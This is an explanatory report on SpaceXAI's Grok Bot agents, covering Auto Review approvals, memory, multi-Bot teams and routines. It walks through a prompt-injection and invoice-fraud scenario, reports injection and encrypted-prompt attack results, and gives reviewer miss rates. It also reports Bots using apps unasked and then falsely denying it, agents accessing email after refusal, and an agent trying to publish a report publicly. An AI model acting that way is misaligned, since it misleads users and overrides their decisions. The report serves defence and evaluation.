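SpaceXAI's security page of 23 November lists five kinds of action that Auto Review checks: commands in the cloud computer's terminal, calls to connected apps, computer use, changes to routines and the events that start them, and delegation (handing part of a job to another agent). The reviewing model takes into account what the user asked for in their own messages. Text from an email or a web page doesn't count as a request, even if it's worded like one.

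Users can add Custom Rules in plain words. An "Ask first" rule describes an action that always needs permission, and an "Allow automatically" rule describes one that normally doesn't. The published rules amount to this procedure:

1. The Bot proposes an action, such as sending a message in Slack, and Grok Bot holds it.
2. If an Ask first rule matches, the user gets an approval card, a message in the chat that shows the action and waits for an answer. Ask first wins even if an Allow automatically rule matches too.
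3. If only an Allow automatically rule matches, the action runs unless the reviewing model finds another reason to stop it.
4. If no rule matches, the model lets the action run, asks the user or refuses it.

The guide to approvals that SpaceXAI updated on the same day mentions only running and asking, so outright refusals may be uncommon.

Cursor had already built an Auto-review for its coding agent, and Grok Bot's version is probably based on it. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the coding version uses a small model because a slow one would hold up every action it reviewed. Its central rule is to be lenient when little is at stake and cautious when a mistake would be costly. The model can also open files before deciding, since whether a command that runs a script is harmless or destructive may depend on the script's contents. To test it, Cursor's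 engineers ran the same case repeatedly. If the model allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they took that as a sign that its instructions were too vague. The same action could therefore pass one review and fail another.

SpaceXAI says Auto Review doesn't check changes to a Bot's memory or most changes to its settings. The memory gap could matter a lot. For example, a Bot might read on a malicious page that a supplier has changed banks, and save that to memory. Auto Review wouldn't check the saved note. It would check a payment the Bot proposed weeks later, but by then the false detail might look like long-established information.

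### Cards, rules and deadlines

An approval card usually has three buttons. "Allow once" runs the action and saves nothing. "Always allow" runs it and saves an "Allow automatically" rule, so similar actions can run without a card. "Deny" stops it, and the Bot won't try that action or ask about it again until the user sends another message. Some cards carry a warning, for instance that the action can't be undone or that it shares data outside the chat.

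A card that comes from an Ask first rule has no "Always allow" button, so a user can't cancel the rule from the card. Cards in group chats don't have the button either, and only the person whose message the Bot is answering can approve them.

Each user can have up to 20 "Allow automatically" rules and 20 "Ask first" rules, and each rule can be up to 1,000 characters long. When a user with 20 "Allow automatically" rules presses "Always allow", the new rule replaces the oldest one. The Bot may then unexpectedly ask about something the old rule allowed, but it gains no permission the user didn't intend to give.

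A card from a chat has no time limit, but it closes if the user sends a new message or changes the Auto Review settings. A card from background work, such as a routine or a message from another Bot, expires after 30 minutes, and the action doesn't run. In the version of SpaceXAI's guide online on 23 October, the limit was about 10 minutes.

Even 30 minutes is short for a product that is supposed to work through the night. If a card appears at 2 a.m. and nobody answers it, it expires by 2:30 and the user wakes up to an unfinished job. Letting the request expire is safe, but it gives users a reason to want fewer cards. SpaceXAI's troubleshooting page suggests choosing "Always allow" for trusted actions as one way to avoid expired approvals. For company staff, SpaceXAI is more cautious and recommends "Allow once" for anything that touches accounts, money or shared resources.

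The user can also switch Auto Review off. The Bot then runs actions without checking them first, and Grok Bot saves the Custom Rules but doesn't apply them, including the Ask first rules. Someone who turned Auto Review off to stop questions about harmless commands would also disable the rule that made the Bot ask before emailing customers. The separate permission for commands on the user's own computer stays in place, as do any checks by a bank or website.

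When a Team Bot works in a chat where nobody can answer a card, it runs without Auto Review unless the company's administrator enforces it. This happens even if nobody has switched Auto Review off. It would be safer to refuse risky actions in those chats, as Grok Bot already does when a background card expires.

SpaceXAI says the "strongest boundary" is a limit written into the request itself, such as an instruction to draft a budget change without making it. Such a limit helps because both the Bot and Auto Review can take it into account, but the Bot's model can still disregard it. Kenneth_Sweetman complained on Cursor's forum, in *Unauthorized Changes by "lazy" agent*, about an agent's changes to a live trading setup. The reply was that written rules are "guidance for the model, not a hard gate". That exchange was about the Cursor editor, but any instruction to a language model has the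 same weakness. For an action that would do real damage, it makes sense to write the limit into the request and also add an Ask first rule.

### A supplier's email with new bank details

Suppose a small company has its suppliers send invoices to its Bot's email address. Each email starts a routine in which the Bot reads the invoice and updates the supplier's record in the accounting software. Then someone emails in a supplier's name and asks the company to pay future invoices into a different account. The Bot proposes to change the supplier's bank details.

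The email might be an ordinary fraud, in which the sender lies and counts on the reader to act on the lie. Or it might contain a prompt injection, which is possible because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can treat part of the material as an instruction. The company's safeguards would work differently against the two.

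The first safeguard is the routine's trigger, which xAI's *Skills and routines* advises defining narrowly. If only emails from known suppliers can start this routine, most strangers can't trigger it, but a thief who has broken into a supplier's mailbox still can.

Grok Bot then labels the email as untrusted data before the model reads it. The label may help the model ignore an instruction hidden in the text, but it does little against a lie, because the Bot's job is to take facts from suppliers' emails.

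Auto Review checks the proposed change whether the Bot makes it through a connected app or in the browser. Its decision may depend on how the user worded the routine. If the routine is only supposed to record the amounts on invoices, a new bank account falls outside the request, and Auto Review has a good reason to stop. If the routine is to "keep supplier records up to date", the change appears to match the request. Auto Review can compare an action with a request, but it can't call the supplier to verify the email.

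An Ask first rule for changes to bank details makes the outcome much more certain, because a matching action always produces a card. The card lasts 30 minutes because the routine is background work. If nobody answers, the old account number stays in the records and the company loses nothing.

If somebody answers, the card shows them the proposed change but can't prove that the new account belongs to the supplier. They need to call the supplier on a number from an older invoice. Email isn't safe for this, because a thief may be reading the mailbox. The Bot also can't send an email from its own address without the user. When a routine writes one, it stays a draft until the user presses "Send". "Always allow" is the worst answer, because it could let the next change of bank details through without a card.

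The best time to catch the fraud is at the change of bank details. The card may look harmless because approving the change doesn't move any money, but the next payment will then look like a routine one to a familiar supplier, and neither the user nor Auto Review will have much reason to stop it.

Grok Bot's other protections do little here. Isolating customers' computers from one another makes no difference, because the Bot is changing its own user's records. Limiting which websites a Bot can reach doesn't help either, because the company wants it to reach the accounting software.

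The simplest remedy is to give the routine less to do. It can record invoice amounts and report any change of bank details to a person, who then makes the change. The company should also be careful when testing the routine, because a test run does real work and could change a real supplier's record.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

SpaceXAI says on its security page that its several layers of defence against prompt injection "reduce, but do not eliminate, risk from malicious content". Two of the layers, the untrusted-data label and Auto Review, depend on a language model's judgement, while others, including approval cards, network restrictions and the separation between users, do not. Companies can also have their own security server screen what the models read. An attack that fools the Bot may still fail because Auto Review detects the odd action that results or the user presses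 "Deny".

The remaining risk is unknown because no one appears to have published a measurement of how often prompt injection succeeds against Grok Bot. Testing a single model wouldn't settle the question, because SpaceXAI doesn't show which model handles a request.

The closest evidence comes from coding agents. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from a firm called Trajectory Labs. Auto mode is Anthropic's counterpart to Auto Review. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which an agent encounters malicious instructions in the material it reads. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. All the agents used the same browser tools.

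| Model and setting | Does a reviewer check actions? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | Yes | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | No | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | Yes | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | No | 19.03% |

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewing actions was associated with a drop of about 70% in successful attacks. But the choice of model mattered even more, since the Claude models without a reviewer did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with one. This is a drawback for Grok Bot's users, who can't choose the model. The test didn't include SpaceXAI's own models or Opus 5.5, which Grok Bot also uses.

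Anthropic paid for this test and did very well in it, which is a reason for some caution about the results. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published them. The test's 72 scenarios are few compared with what strangers might send to a Bot that reads email all day. Even a success rate well below 1% could be worthwhile for an attacker who sends the same message to thousands of agents. OpenAI's models were easier to attack on browser tasks, which may be the most relevant result for Grok Bot, since a Bot uses the browser whenever it has no suitable app.

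Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, plant artificial attacks in records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come just from tuning the reviewer to known attacks. A reviewer for office work would presumably need similar context, such as which email addresses belong to colleagues and which bank accounts the company has paid before.

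The only public evidence about SpaceXAI's own products is an attack devised by Adversa AI, which gives the Grok chatbot encrypted instructions. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), the chatbot was still leaking data in August, although the researchers had reported the problem in June. Two months without a fix is a poor record for a company that asks people to connect their mailboxes. The researchers believe that such attacks get past filters because the filters inspect the text before it is decrypted. Auto Review should be harder to fool because, even when an attacker disguises the instructions, the Bot has to propose an action before it can do any harm, and Auto Review can inspect that action.

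### Reported failures of Grok Bot

Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reports that Ido Hoorvitch, a researcher at the security company NewCore, found Bots using connected apps without being asked. From time to time, a Bot would start work in the background, look at its context and use the user's connected apps to check on things. These check-ins left no trace in the chat, and telling the Bot to stop didn't end them. When asked, the Bot replied that it had taken no action.

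The Bot did ask before it changed anything in an app, so the approval system worked as SpaceXSI designed it. The check-ins were deliberate too. Version 1.0, released on 2 November, made Bots "proactive", as SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) puts it, so that they can notice work that needs doing and offer to take it on. A Bot can hardly notice such work without looking around first.

Reading email unprompted still carries risks, since any message could contain a prompt injection and its contents may go to an outside company's model. The false denials are worse, because a user who asked a direct question got a wrong answer and had no record to check it against. They probably arose because the background work never entered the chat history that the Bot consults when someone asks what it has been doing. SpaceXAI's troubleshooting page tells users to send "Stop now" to end work, but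 that wouldn't have been enough for these check-ins.

NewCore reported the behaviour on 4 November. Eight days later, a "proactive messages" switch appeared in the Cursor dashboard. It lets a team's administrator turn off the check-ins, which otherwise stay on. SpaceXAI didn't answer requests for comment.

A report from the same day may partly cover the same research. קאהאן (2026), in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים*, on the Israeli news site ynet, described three Israeli studies of security and privacy failures in Grok products. In one failure, AI agents tried to access users' email and calendars after the users had refused. This is a more serious charge than reading without asking, because "Deny" is supposed to remain in effect until the user's next message.

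Researchers at the security firm Profero found eight weaknesses in Grok Bot, according to וואלה's *סכנה* (2026), an article of 9 November on the Israeli site Walla. Hackers could have used them to take over a user's working environment remotely and steal sensitive information, though the finding is not evidence that anyone has done so.

Shane Mac, a chief executive, was harmed when his bank balances and spending appeared in his company's Slack. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, traced the leak to the cloud computer that his agents shared. No attack was needed, because one agent could reach information that he had meant for another. By late November, approval cards could carry a warning that fits this mistake, "This shares your data outside this chat", but it helps only if Auto Review notices the problem and someone reads the card.

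Other companies' agents have also tried to do things nobody wanted. Anthropic describes an incident among its own staff in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

SpaceXAI promises that a Bot won't retry an action the user has denied, but an agent might try a different action with the same result, such as opening a service's website after the user has refused to let it use the app. Any system of approvals has this problem. Auto Review would have to recognise that the two actions are equivalent. Users can make this easier by describing the result they don't want, such as any message to a customer, instead of naming one app.

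### When people stop reading the cards

Anthropic's data from Claude Code suggest that having a Bot ask about everything isn't the safest approach. Users approved 97% of permission requests, most of which were probably harmless. By June, 62% of users had also at some point either bypassed permission checks altogether or told Claude Code to stop asking about terminal commands.

Anthropic then tested how carefully people read permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

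The testers had less reason to be careful than a Grok Bot user would, because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. A terminal command is also harder to read than a card about sending an email to a named customer. People seem to pay more attention when the question is about the work itself. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This supports SpaceXAI's decision to let most actions run and keep the cards for the few that matter.

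However, the 89% figure doesn't apply to a system in which the reviewer refers doubtful actions to a person. When auto mode blocks a command, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. When Auto Review flags an action, the user often gets a card and can approve the action anyway. Of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked in the experiment, the testers had approved 800. If all 937 had become cards, and people had answered as the testers did, most of the commands would have gone ahead. People would probably answer more carefully if cards were rarer, but the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

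According to Gomes and McPeak, Auto-review in the coding agent Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Some corporate customers had previously seen roughly 40% of their agents' actions blocked. Cursor tuned the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions, plus invented cases of dangerous behaviour. But Gomes and McPeak don't say how many dangerous actions it lets through, so the low rate of interruptions could mean either that it judges actions accurately or that it misses dangerous ones.

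SpaceXAI's launch post presents less checking as a sign of success. Emma, who works in operations, used to check on her Bots every 15 minutes and now leaves them to work. Bennett, a salesman, showed his Bot a task once and now "fully trust[s] it to run forever", without verifying or reviewing its work. Emma's account is easier to defend because she watched her Bots for a while first. One demonstration can't have shown Bennett how his Bot handles an outdated customer record or a change to a website.

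Auto Review doesn't replace the checking that Bennett gave up, either. It assesses whether an action is risky and whether the user wanted it. An email that quotes last year's price to the right customer could pass both tests. Bennett could safely stop approving every email, but he should still read a few each week.

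## Named Bots instead of chats: memory, visibility and teamwork

Leaving an agent to work for weeks, as Emma and Bennett do, would be awkward in an ordinary chatbot, where people start a new conversation for each problem and soon lose track of the old ones. SpaceXAI's designers begin their 3 September essay with this difference. They argue that a chat suits a single question, and that it hardly matters that people rarely go back further than their five most recent chats. But they say an agent that has to remember earlier work and be responsible for something next week needs a lasting identity.

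The designers also thought that AI products had accumulated too many concepts. They list 14, from context windows and system prompts to sandboxes, and kept five for users to deal with:

- **Bots** are lasting agents, each with its own identity and memory.
- **Chats** are where the user talks to a Bot.
- **Prompts** are instructions. The user can give one once, save it as a skill or have a routine repeat it.
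- **Tools** are whatever a Bot uses to find information or act, such as connected apps and the browser.
- **Artifacts** are the documents, code and other lasting things that Bots make or change.

Counting skills and routines as prompts is a neat simplification, because all three are instructions that differ mainly in when the Bot receives them. By mid-November, though, the short list had grown, and users could also come across Vault, Pages, templates, Team Bots and a primary Bot.

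The designers chose Bots from the five objects to organise the app, so the sidebar lists Bots. Beside each Bot's name is its latest news, such as eight drafted introductions waiting for the user to send them. A chatbot's sidebar instead lists the user's past requests, such as comparing three competitors' slide decks. Listing Bots makes it easier for someone with several jobs running to see where they are needed, but harder to find what they learned about a topic three weeks ago.

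### Showing activity without inviting supervision

The designers wanted users to recognise each Bot from its avatar without reading the name. Watercolour and clay styles had character but too much detail for a small picture, while simpler styles made the Bots look alike. They settled on simple shapes with expressive eyes and varied the accessories. The avatar's movement also shows whether the Bot is idle, thinking, working, waiting, blocked or done.

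The designers found it harder to decide how much of a Bot's work to show. With three animated dots, users couldn't tell whether a Bot was working or stuck. When the designers showed a short description of the current step, people wanted to see the other steps too. In SpaceXAI's user research, people mostly wanted to know that the Bot hadn't stalled or gone off track. The designers therefore made the avatar move while the Bot is active, and users can hover over it to see the current action. The movement doesn't show whether the work is going well, because the avatar also moves when the Bot is doing the wrong thing.

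The designers tried four ways of showing the cloud computer. A floating window covered the conversation, and a full-screen view replaced it. A pop-up made it easy to check in but made the Bot's workspace seem like an interruption. Placing the computer beside the chat kept the work constantly visible, which encouraged users to watch it. In general, the more prominent the computer was, the more it encouraged users to supervise the Bot, but the designers wanted them to delegate.

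They therefore gave users three levels of access. The first is "status", an icon in the title bar that turns purple while the computer is active. Clicking the icon opens the second, "preview", a side panel where the user can follow the work next to the conversation. The third, "takeover", which is also used for sign-ins, opens the computer full screen.

For sorting receipts, supervision is mostly a waste of time, and the design makes sense. For work where mistakes are expensive, it would help to know how often people who watched caught one, but the essay gives no figures. Someone who doesn't watch can still read the chat afterwards. According to SpaceXAI's *Message and collaborate*, updated on 12 November, the chat shows the Bot's use of tools and the computer, the files it created and its requests for approval. For an overnight job, this record is more useful than a live view if it is complete,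 but the background check-ins that NewCore's researcher found in November weren't in it.

### What a Bot remembers

Each Bot has its own memory and routines, but all of a user's Bots can use the tools and skills on the account. SpaceXAI gives the example of a legal Bot that needs the history of a dispute and a finance Bot that needs years of financial records. If both were stored in one large memory, it would be harder to give each Bot the information relevant to its work.

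According to SpaceXAI's *Create and manage Bots* (12 November), a Bot's memory holds the user's preferences, rules the user has asked it to keep, facts about the user and a dated log of their work together. The Bot decides what to save without asking, and not every save appears in the chat. Resetting a conversation clears the messages but keeps the memory, while deleting the Bot erases both.

All of a user's Bots share a few facts, such as the user's name and time zone. Any Bot can correct a shared fact, but only the Bot that saved it can remove it completely. Deleting a Bot also deletes the shared facts it saved, so deleting an old one could leave the others without the user's time zone.

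Users can't read a personal Bot's memory directly. They have to ask the Bot what it remembers, then tell it what to correct or forget. This is easy, but a language model writes the answer and may leave something out. Bots have already given false answers about their own background work. A list that users could read and edit would be much easier to trust, especially because Auto Review doesn't check what a Bot saves to memory.

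The missing list matters more now that personal Bots keep their standing rules in memory. These Bots used to have a description, a text that the user wrote and could reread, and an earlier version of Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* told users to put safety limits there "rather than in memory". SpaceXSI has since removed the description from personal Bots. It recommends backing up safety limits with approvals and Auto Review rules, which is sensible because the user can at least see those rules in the settings.

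The change also creates a risk for people who duplicate a Bot, for instance to have one for each sales region. The copy gets the original's settings, skills and routines but not its learned memory. If the user once told the original never to contact customers without approval, that instruction presumably doesn't carry over. An Ask first rule would still apply to the copy, but the user would need to repeat any other limits before giving it work.

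Although Bots have separate memories, they can pick up one another's information from files and browser sessions on the shared computer, from group chats and from direct messages. A Bot in a group chat can also use what its user told it privately, and everyone in the group can read its replies. SpaceXAI's remedy is to tell the Bot what to keep out of the group, but this is a weak safeguard for confidential information because the Bot may not follow the instruction.

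Even an accurate memory can go out of date. Suppose a sales Bot learns in September that a product costs $40 a month, and the price goes up in October. The Bot may still quote the old price from memory, and the quote will look normal even though the company's price list has the new one. SpaceXAI therefore tells users to keep facts that change in the system they come from and to have the Bot look them up again before an important decision. Memory is better suited to things that rarely change, such as how someone likes their reports laid out.

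### How Bots work together

A Bot can send another Bot a direct message. The second Bot wakes, handles the request and may reply later, while the first works on something else. The user can see the exchange in the conversation. This is useful when one Bot has information about the customer database and another writes the weekly report. However, a personal Bot can't hand work over from a Slack channel, because several people share the channel and the Bot has to be acting for one person.

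Grok Bot has no setting to stop Bots from messaging each other. SpaceXAI advises users to tell the Bots not to and to have each one remember the instruction. Unwanted exchanges could use a lot of the user's allowance, since every reply counts toward it, including those between Bots.

For a job with several stages, the user can put between two and six Bots in a group chat. If a message doesn't name anyone, the Bots decide which of them should answer. SpaceXAI suggests naming one Bot for each stage. In its example, a researcher gathers material and links every claim, a writer turns the findings into a draft, and a reviewer checks the draft against the sources. If two Bots work on the same stage at once, they tend to duplicate work and send needless updates.

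Someone still has to coordinate the Bots. The designers considered dashboards, assignment boards and handoff controls, but each gave the user more coordinating to do. Meanwhile, some users had created a "Chief of Staff" Bot that assigned work to the others, so they only had to talk to one. By 12 November, SpaceXAI had made this a standard feature called the primary Bot. It is the user's main contact, checks in unprompted and coordinates the other Bots. The app suggests creating one if the user has none. In an example from SpaceXAI's documentation of 19 November, the user asks whether there is any news and the primary Bot answers for all the Bots.

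A primary Bot saves the user from opening ten chats every morning, but it only summarizes the other Bots' reports on their own work. If the invoicing Bot wrongly reports that it sent an invoice, the primary Bot may repeat the mistake. Users can open the messages behind a summary, which is sometimes worth doing for anything involving money or customers.

SpaceXAI's design essay gives practical limits of roughly 50 Bots per account and six per group chat. Cursor's earlier documentation also counted group chats toward the 50. Few people should need that many. Cursor recommends a separate Bot for work with its own goal, tools, working style, approval limits or schedule, and warns that a "General Helper" gets little guidance from its role. Copes also advises against creating five Bots on the first day. A narrow role helps a Bot work out what to remember and when to ask, but it doesn't limit what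 the Bot can access.

### Copying a Bot or sharing one

Users can share a Bot they have set up as a template or, on a Team or Enterprise plan, as a Team Bot. A template gives each recipient a separate Bot to customise, while colleagues using a Team Bot all talk to the same one.

| | Copied template | Team Bot |
|---|---|---|
| What others receive | Their own copy of the Bot's identity, description, skills and routines | Access to one Bot, including files, apps and secrets its owner adds |
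| Conversations | The creator's chats are not included | Each person's chat is private, even from the owner |
| Memory | Each copy builds its own | Separate for each person, plus what the Bot learns for the team |
| Who can get it | Anyone with the link, unless the team restricts sharing | The whole team, or chosen people and groups |
| Effect of deletion | Deleting the template turns off its link | Deleting the Bot removes it for everyone |

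A new template link is public by default except on Enterprise teams, so the creator has to remove customer names and internal web addresses before creating the link.

When a Team Bot learns something from a colleague for the whole team, the owner or a "Manager" has to approve it. Personal Bots save things without asking, but the extra care is right here because one person's mistake could mislead everyone. The Team Bot also keeps a separate memory of each user, according to SpaceXAI's *Team Bots* (2026), and doesn't receive the facts that a colleague's own Bots share.

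*Your next sales teammate should be a Grok Bot* (Wang, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how SpaceXAI's sales staff moved from personal Bots to shared ones. Sales representatives first built their own Bots to research customers and prepare for meetings. The team then combined the best of these into three Team Bots, one for researching accounts, one for preparing quotes and one for reviewing unusual contract terms. When someone improves a Team Bot, every user benefits without changing their own setup. Errors are shared too, so a wrong discount rule in the quoting Bot would reach the whole sales force.

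A shared agent can also disrupt how people work together. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent, proactive agent that several teams used at a large technology company. The agent upset unwritten rules of collaboration, and staff had to work out how to relate to it and how far to trust it. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how common such problems are, but it gives companies a reason to decide early who may assign work to a Team Bot and who is responsible for the result.

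### The case for shorter conversations

Each Bot has one endless conversation, which doesn't suit everyone. In *Grok Bots as always-on workers vs topic threads*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, Hertz describes using many short threads in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, one for each issue, which also serve as a record to return to. Cursor's staff confirmed that Grok Bot has no equivalent and suggested creating a Bot for each long-lived topic, hiding it when the topic is finished and using search as the archive.

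Another user in the discussion, Xariann, objected that a long conversation uses more of the user's allowance, even when most of it has nothing to do with the latest question. This happens because a language model keeps nothing between requests, so the service has to resend the earlier conversation each time. Grok Bot eventually replaces old messages with a summary, a process called compaction, but Xariann pointed out that details may get lost.

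Cursor's staff replied that one Bot per topic keeps each conversation smaller, and that Bots are "cheap". This works, but it gives up much of the argument for using named Bots instead of chats, because a Bot that exists for one topic and then disappears from the sidebar is effectively a chat thread with an avatar. Someone who opens ten topics a week would also reach the 50-Bot limit in five weeks if hidden Bots count toward it. Separate conversations within one Bot would be better, and Cursor says it is tracking that request.

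In *Mary, Mary, quite contrary, how long do your agents live?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that long sessions do harm. He imagines telling an agent in March to cancel morning meetings because of a cold, and finding that it still avoids mornings in November. A malicious calendar invitation could have a similarly delayed effect, because the agent that read it still has access to the calendar months later. Compaction can cause the opposite problem by deleting instructions that should have lasted. Tunguz cites a 2026 paper by Shiyang Chen in which compaction dropped standing rules in 30–59% of episodes.

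Tunguz's alternative is a coordinator whose session lasts 24 hours. In the morning, it reads the day's calendar and a file of preferences. During the day, it hands each task to a specialist that has only the tools for that task and disappears after about 30 seconds. At midnight, the coordinator saves anything of lasting value to the file and discards the conversation.

Tunguz's position is partly compatible with Grok Bot, because he also wants the user's preferences to survive, and Grok Bot already stores memory separately from the conversation. A user can get part of what he wants by resetting a Bot's conversation, though that loses the record Hertz wants to keep. The midnight summary can also introduce errors. If it wrongly records the March cold as a lasting preference, the coordinator will read the error every morning.

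Tunguz's design has two advantages, however. Its memory is a file that the user can open and correct, and a specialist that drafts emails can't access the calendar. Grok Bot users can't inspect memory in this way, and every Bot can use every connected app. SpaceXAI could offer both advantages without giving up named Bots by adding a memory page and letting users choose which apps each Bot may use. That would answer most of Tunguz's case, though the cost of long conversations would remain.

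### Whether several agents do better than one

Dividing work among agents can help a lot when the parts are independent. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers, which could search in different directions at once, outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on its internal research test. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of the advantage came from the extra tokens.

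*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which agents could split into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. Coordinators also helped contain errors, which grew 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator and 17.2-fold among agents that worked independently.

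Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and neither tested Grok Bot. They also tested agents assembled for a task, so their results support dividing some kinds of work but are little evidence of whether agents should have permanent names and memories. Researching 20 possible customers is a good job for a Grok Bot user to divide, because what one Bot finds about the first company hardly affects the search for the second. Negotiating a contract is a poor one, because each reply depends on everything agreed so far, and a Bot that takes over halfway may miss something. This evidence fits the advice in an earlier version of SpaceXAI's *Create and manage Bots*, which was to start with one Bot responsible for the whole result and add another only when the work has a stable specialist role.

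## Work that starts without a prompt

A Bot starts work only when someone asks, unless the user gives it a routine. A routine is a standing job that starts on a schedule or after an event, such as a new message in a Slack channel. It usually relies on a skill, which is a saved description of how to do the task. For instance, the skill for a weekly customer review might list the systems to check and define which customers count as at risk. The routine would have one Bot carry out that review every Monday at nine.

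Keeping the method in a skill, separate from the routine that sets the timing, is useful because Bots share skills. Two routines can use the same skill, and correcting it improves both. A team member can also publish a skill for colleagues, but later edits reach the team's copy only when the author chooses "Sync". A routine belongs to a single Bot and is deleted with it.

SpaceXAI's designers at first treated routines as a secondary setting. As more of the Bots' work came to depend on routines, SpaceXAI moved them into each Bot's main interface, and the chat now shows which ones ran.

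### From one request to a standing job

xAI's documentation on routines, updated on 19 November, advises users to have the Bot do the job once, correct it until the results are dependable, save the method as a skill, and only then automate it. Copes recommends the same order and warns against saving "the first lucky run".

When correcting a task, the user should fix the method instead of the finished product. Copes has a Bot that reviews a blog every day, and its traffic comparison didn't account for weekends always being quieter. Editing the report would have fixed the problem for only one day, so Copes has the Bot compare each day with the same weekday in the previous four weeks, which fixes every later report as well.

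The decisions people make without noticing are the hardest to write down. Copes relays some questions from Lauren Tan, who works on Grok Bot, using the example of a small business that takes bookings. If an email and the booking system give different times, which one should the Bot trust? When is a booking finished? The appointment has to be in the system and the customer needs a confirmation, so sending an email isn't enough. The Bot should also keep a list of bookings waiting for a missing detail, or it may create a duplicate when the detail arrives.

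A good skill covers these decisions along with the steps, the access the Bot needs, how to check the result and which actions require approval. Copes warns that a skill that is too vague leaves the Bot wandering and retrying, while one that is too rigid breaks as soon as an input changes slightly.

The user should then try the skill on a second input. Cursor's *Grok Bot use cases* advises creating a routine only after defining what happens when a run fails or has to start again. If a run stops after drafting 12 of 25 emails and the next run starts over, the user gets 12 duplicates, so the skill should have the Bot check for existing drafts first.

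To create a routine, the user describes it to the Bot in chat, including when it should run (for example, "every weekday at 8:00 AM"), and then checks the saved schedule. A routine created at 8:05 for 8:00 won't run until the next day. Some routines have a "Test" button that runs them immediately, and this test does real work. For the others, the user can ask the Bot in chat to do the same job once.

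### Teaching by demonstration

Users can use "Teach a task" for tasks that are easier to show than to describe. The user opens the Bot's computer, describes the result they will demonstrate and does the task once in the Bot's browser. Grok Bot records the screen for up to ten minutes, without microphone audio, and the Bot turns the recording into a draft skill. The user then adds anything the recording couldn't show, such as what to do when a page is missing, and tries the skill on a safe example.

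SpaceXAI promised more than this in its launch post. It invited users to have a Bot "follow along" the next time they did a job, and claimed the Bot would save the workflow as a routine and run it alone after that. But the August version of xAI's guide already described a draft skill that needed testing and a feature that some users might not have yet. On 12 November, SpaceXAI still warned that the rollout might be gradual.

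The guide is more believable than the launch post, because a recording captures what someone did but not why. Suppose a sales representative skips a company because a colleague is already negotiating with it. The recording shows only that the representative scrolled past, so the Bot can't determine from the recording whether to skip that company, all companies of that size or the third name on every list.

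Krista Letz, who sells to large companies for SpaceXAI, describes a more realistic way of teaching Bots in xAI's *Grok Bot for GTM* ("go-to-market", meaning sales and marketing). The first time Letz does a task with a Bot, Letz demonstrates it and has the Bot turn the recording into a skill. In one demonstration, Letz showed a Bot how Letz researches people on X. Whenever Letz corrects a Bot afterward, it adds the correction to the skill. Letz is as enthusiastic about the product as Bennett, a colleague, but has a much better method than Bennett, who showed a Bot a workflow once and stopped checking.

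### What can start a routine

In August, the only examples xAI's guide gave of services whose events could start a routine were Slack and GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. By November, the guide listed more. The examples below come from the November guide and SpaceXAI's September design essay.

| Trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| Schedule | Weekdays at 8 a.m.; every 30 minutes; the first of each month |
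| Code repository (GitHub) | Someone proposes a change to the code; automatic checks fail; a comment contains "/fix" |
| Issue tracker (Linear) | Someone creates an issue or moves it to "In Review" |
| Fault and incident alerts (Sentry, PagerDuty) | A monitoring tool reports a new incident |
| Slack | Someone mentions the Bot, uses a chosen phrase or reacts to a message |
| Webhook | Another program sends a request to the routine's web address |
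| Email | A message arrives at the Bots' own address |

Event triggers need their own connections. The Slack app lets a Bot read and post messages, but a Slack trigger works only if the user has also connected Slack to the Cursor account that owns the Bot. Without that connection, the Bot can still post in Slack, but new messages there won't trigger it.

The trigger should also be narrow. In one of xAI's examples, a routine starts only when a message in the customer-escalations channel contains both a link to a support ticket and the phrase "needs repro". The Bot then reproduces the fault in a test copy of the product and reports in its own chat. A routine that starts on every message in a busy channel would use more of the user's weekly allowance and expose the Bot to much more text from strangers, which could mislead it.

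Webhooks are the most flexible option because almost any program can send one. The sender includes a secret key, and the Bot receives the attached data along with the routine's instruction. Gareth Wilson of Hookdeck complains that users can't check who sent a request or filter which events start a run. Hookdeck sells a service that does both. The complaint about senders is somewhat overstated, since the key keeps out anyone who doesn't have it, but a leaked key would let a stranger start the routine with data of their choosing. The complaint about filtering is fair, because the Bot can be told to ignore irrelevant events but only does so after the run has started.

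### The Bots' email address

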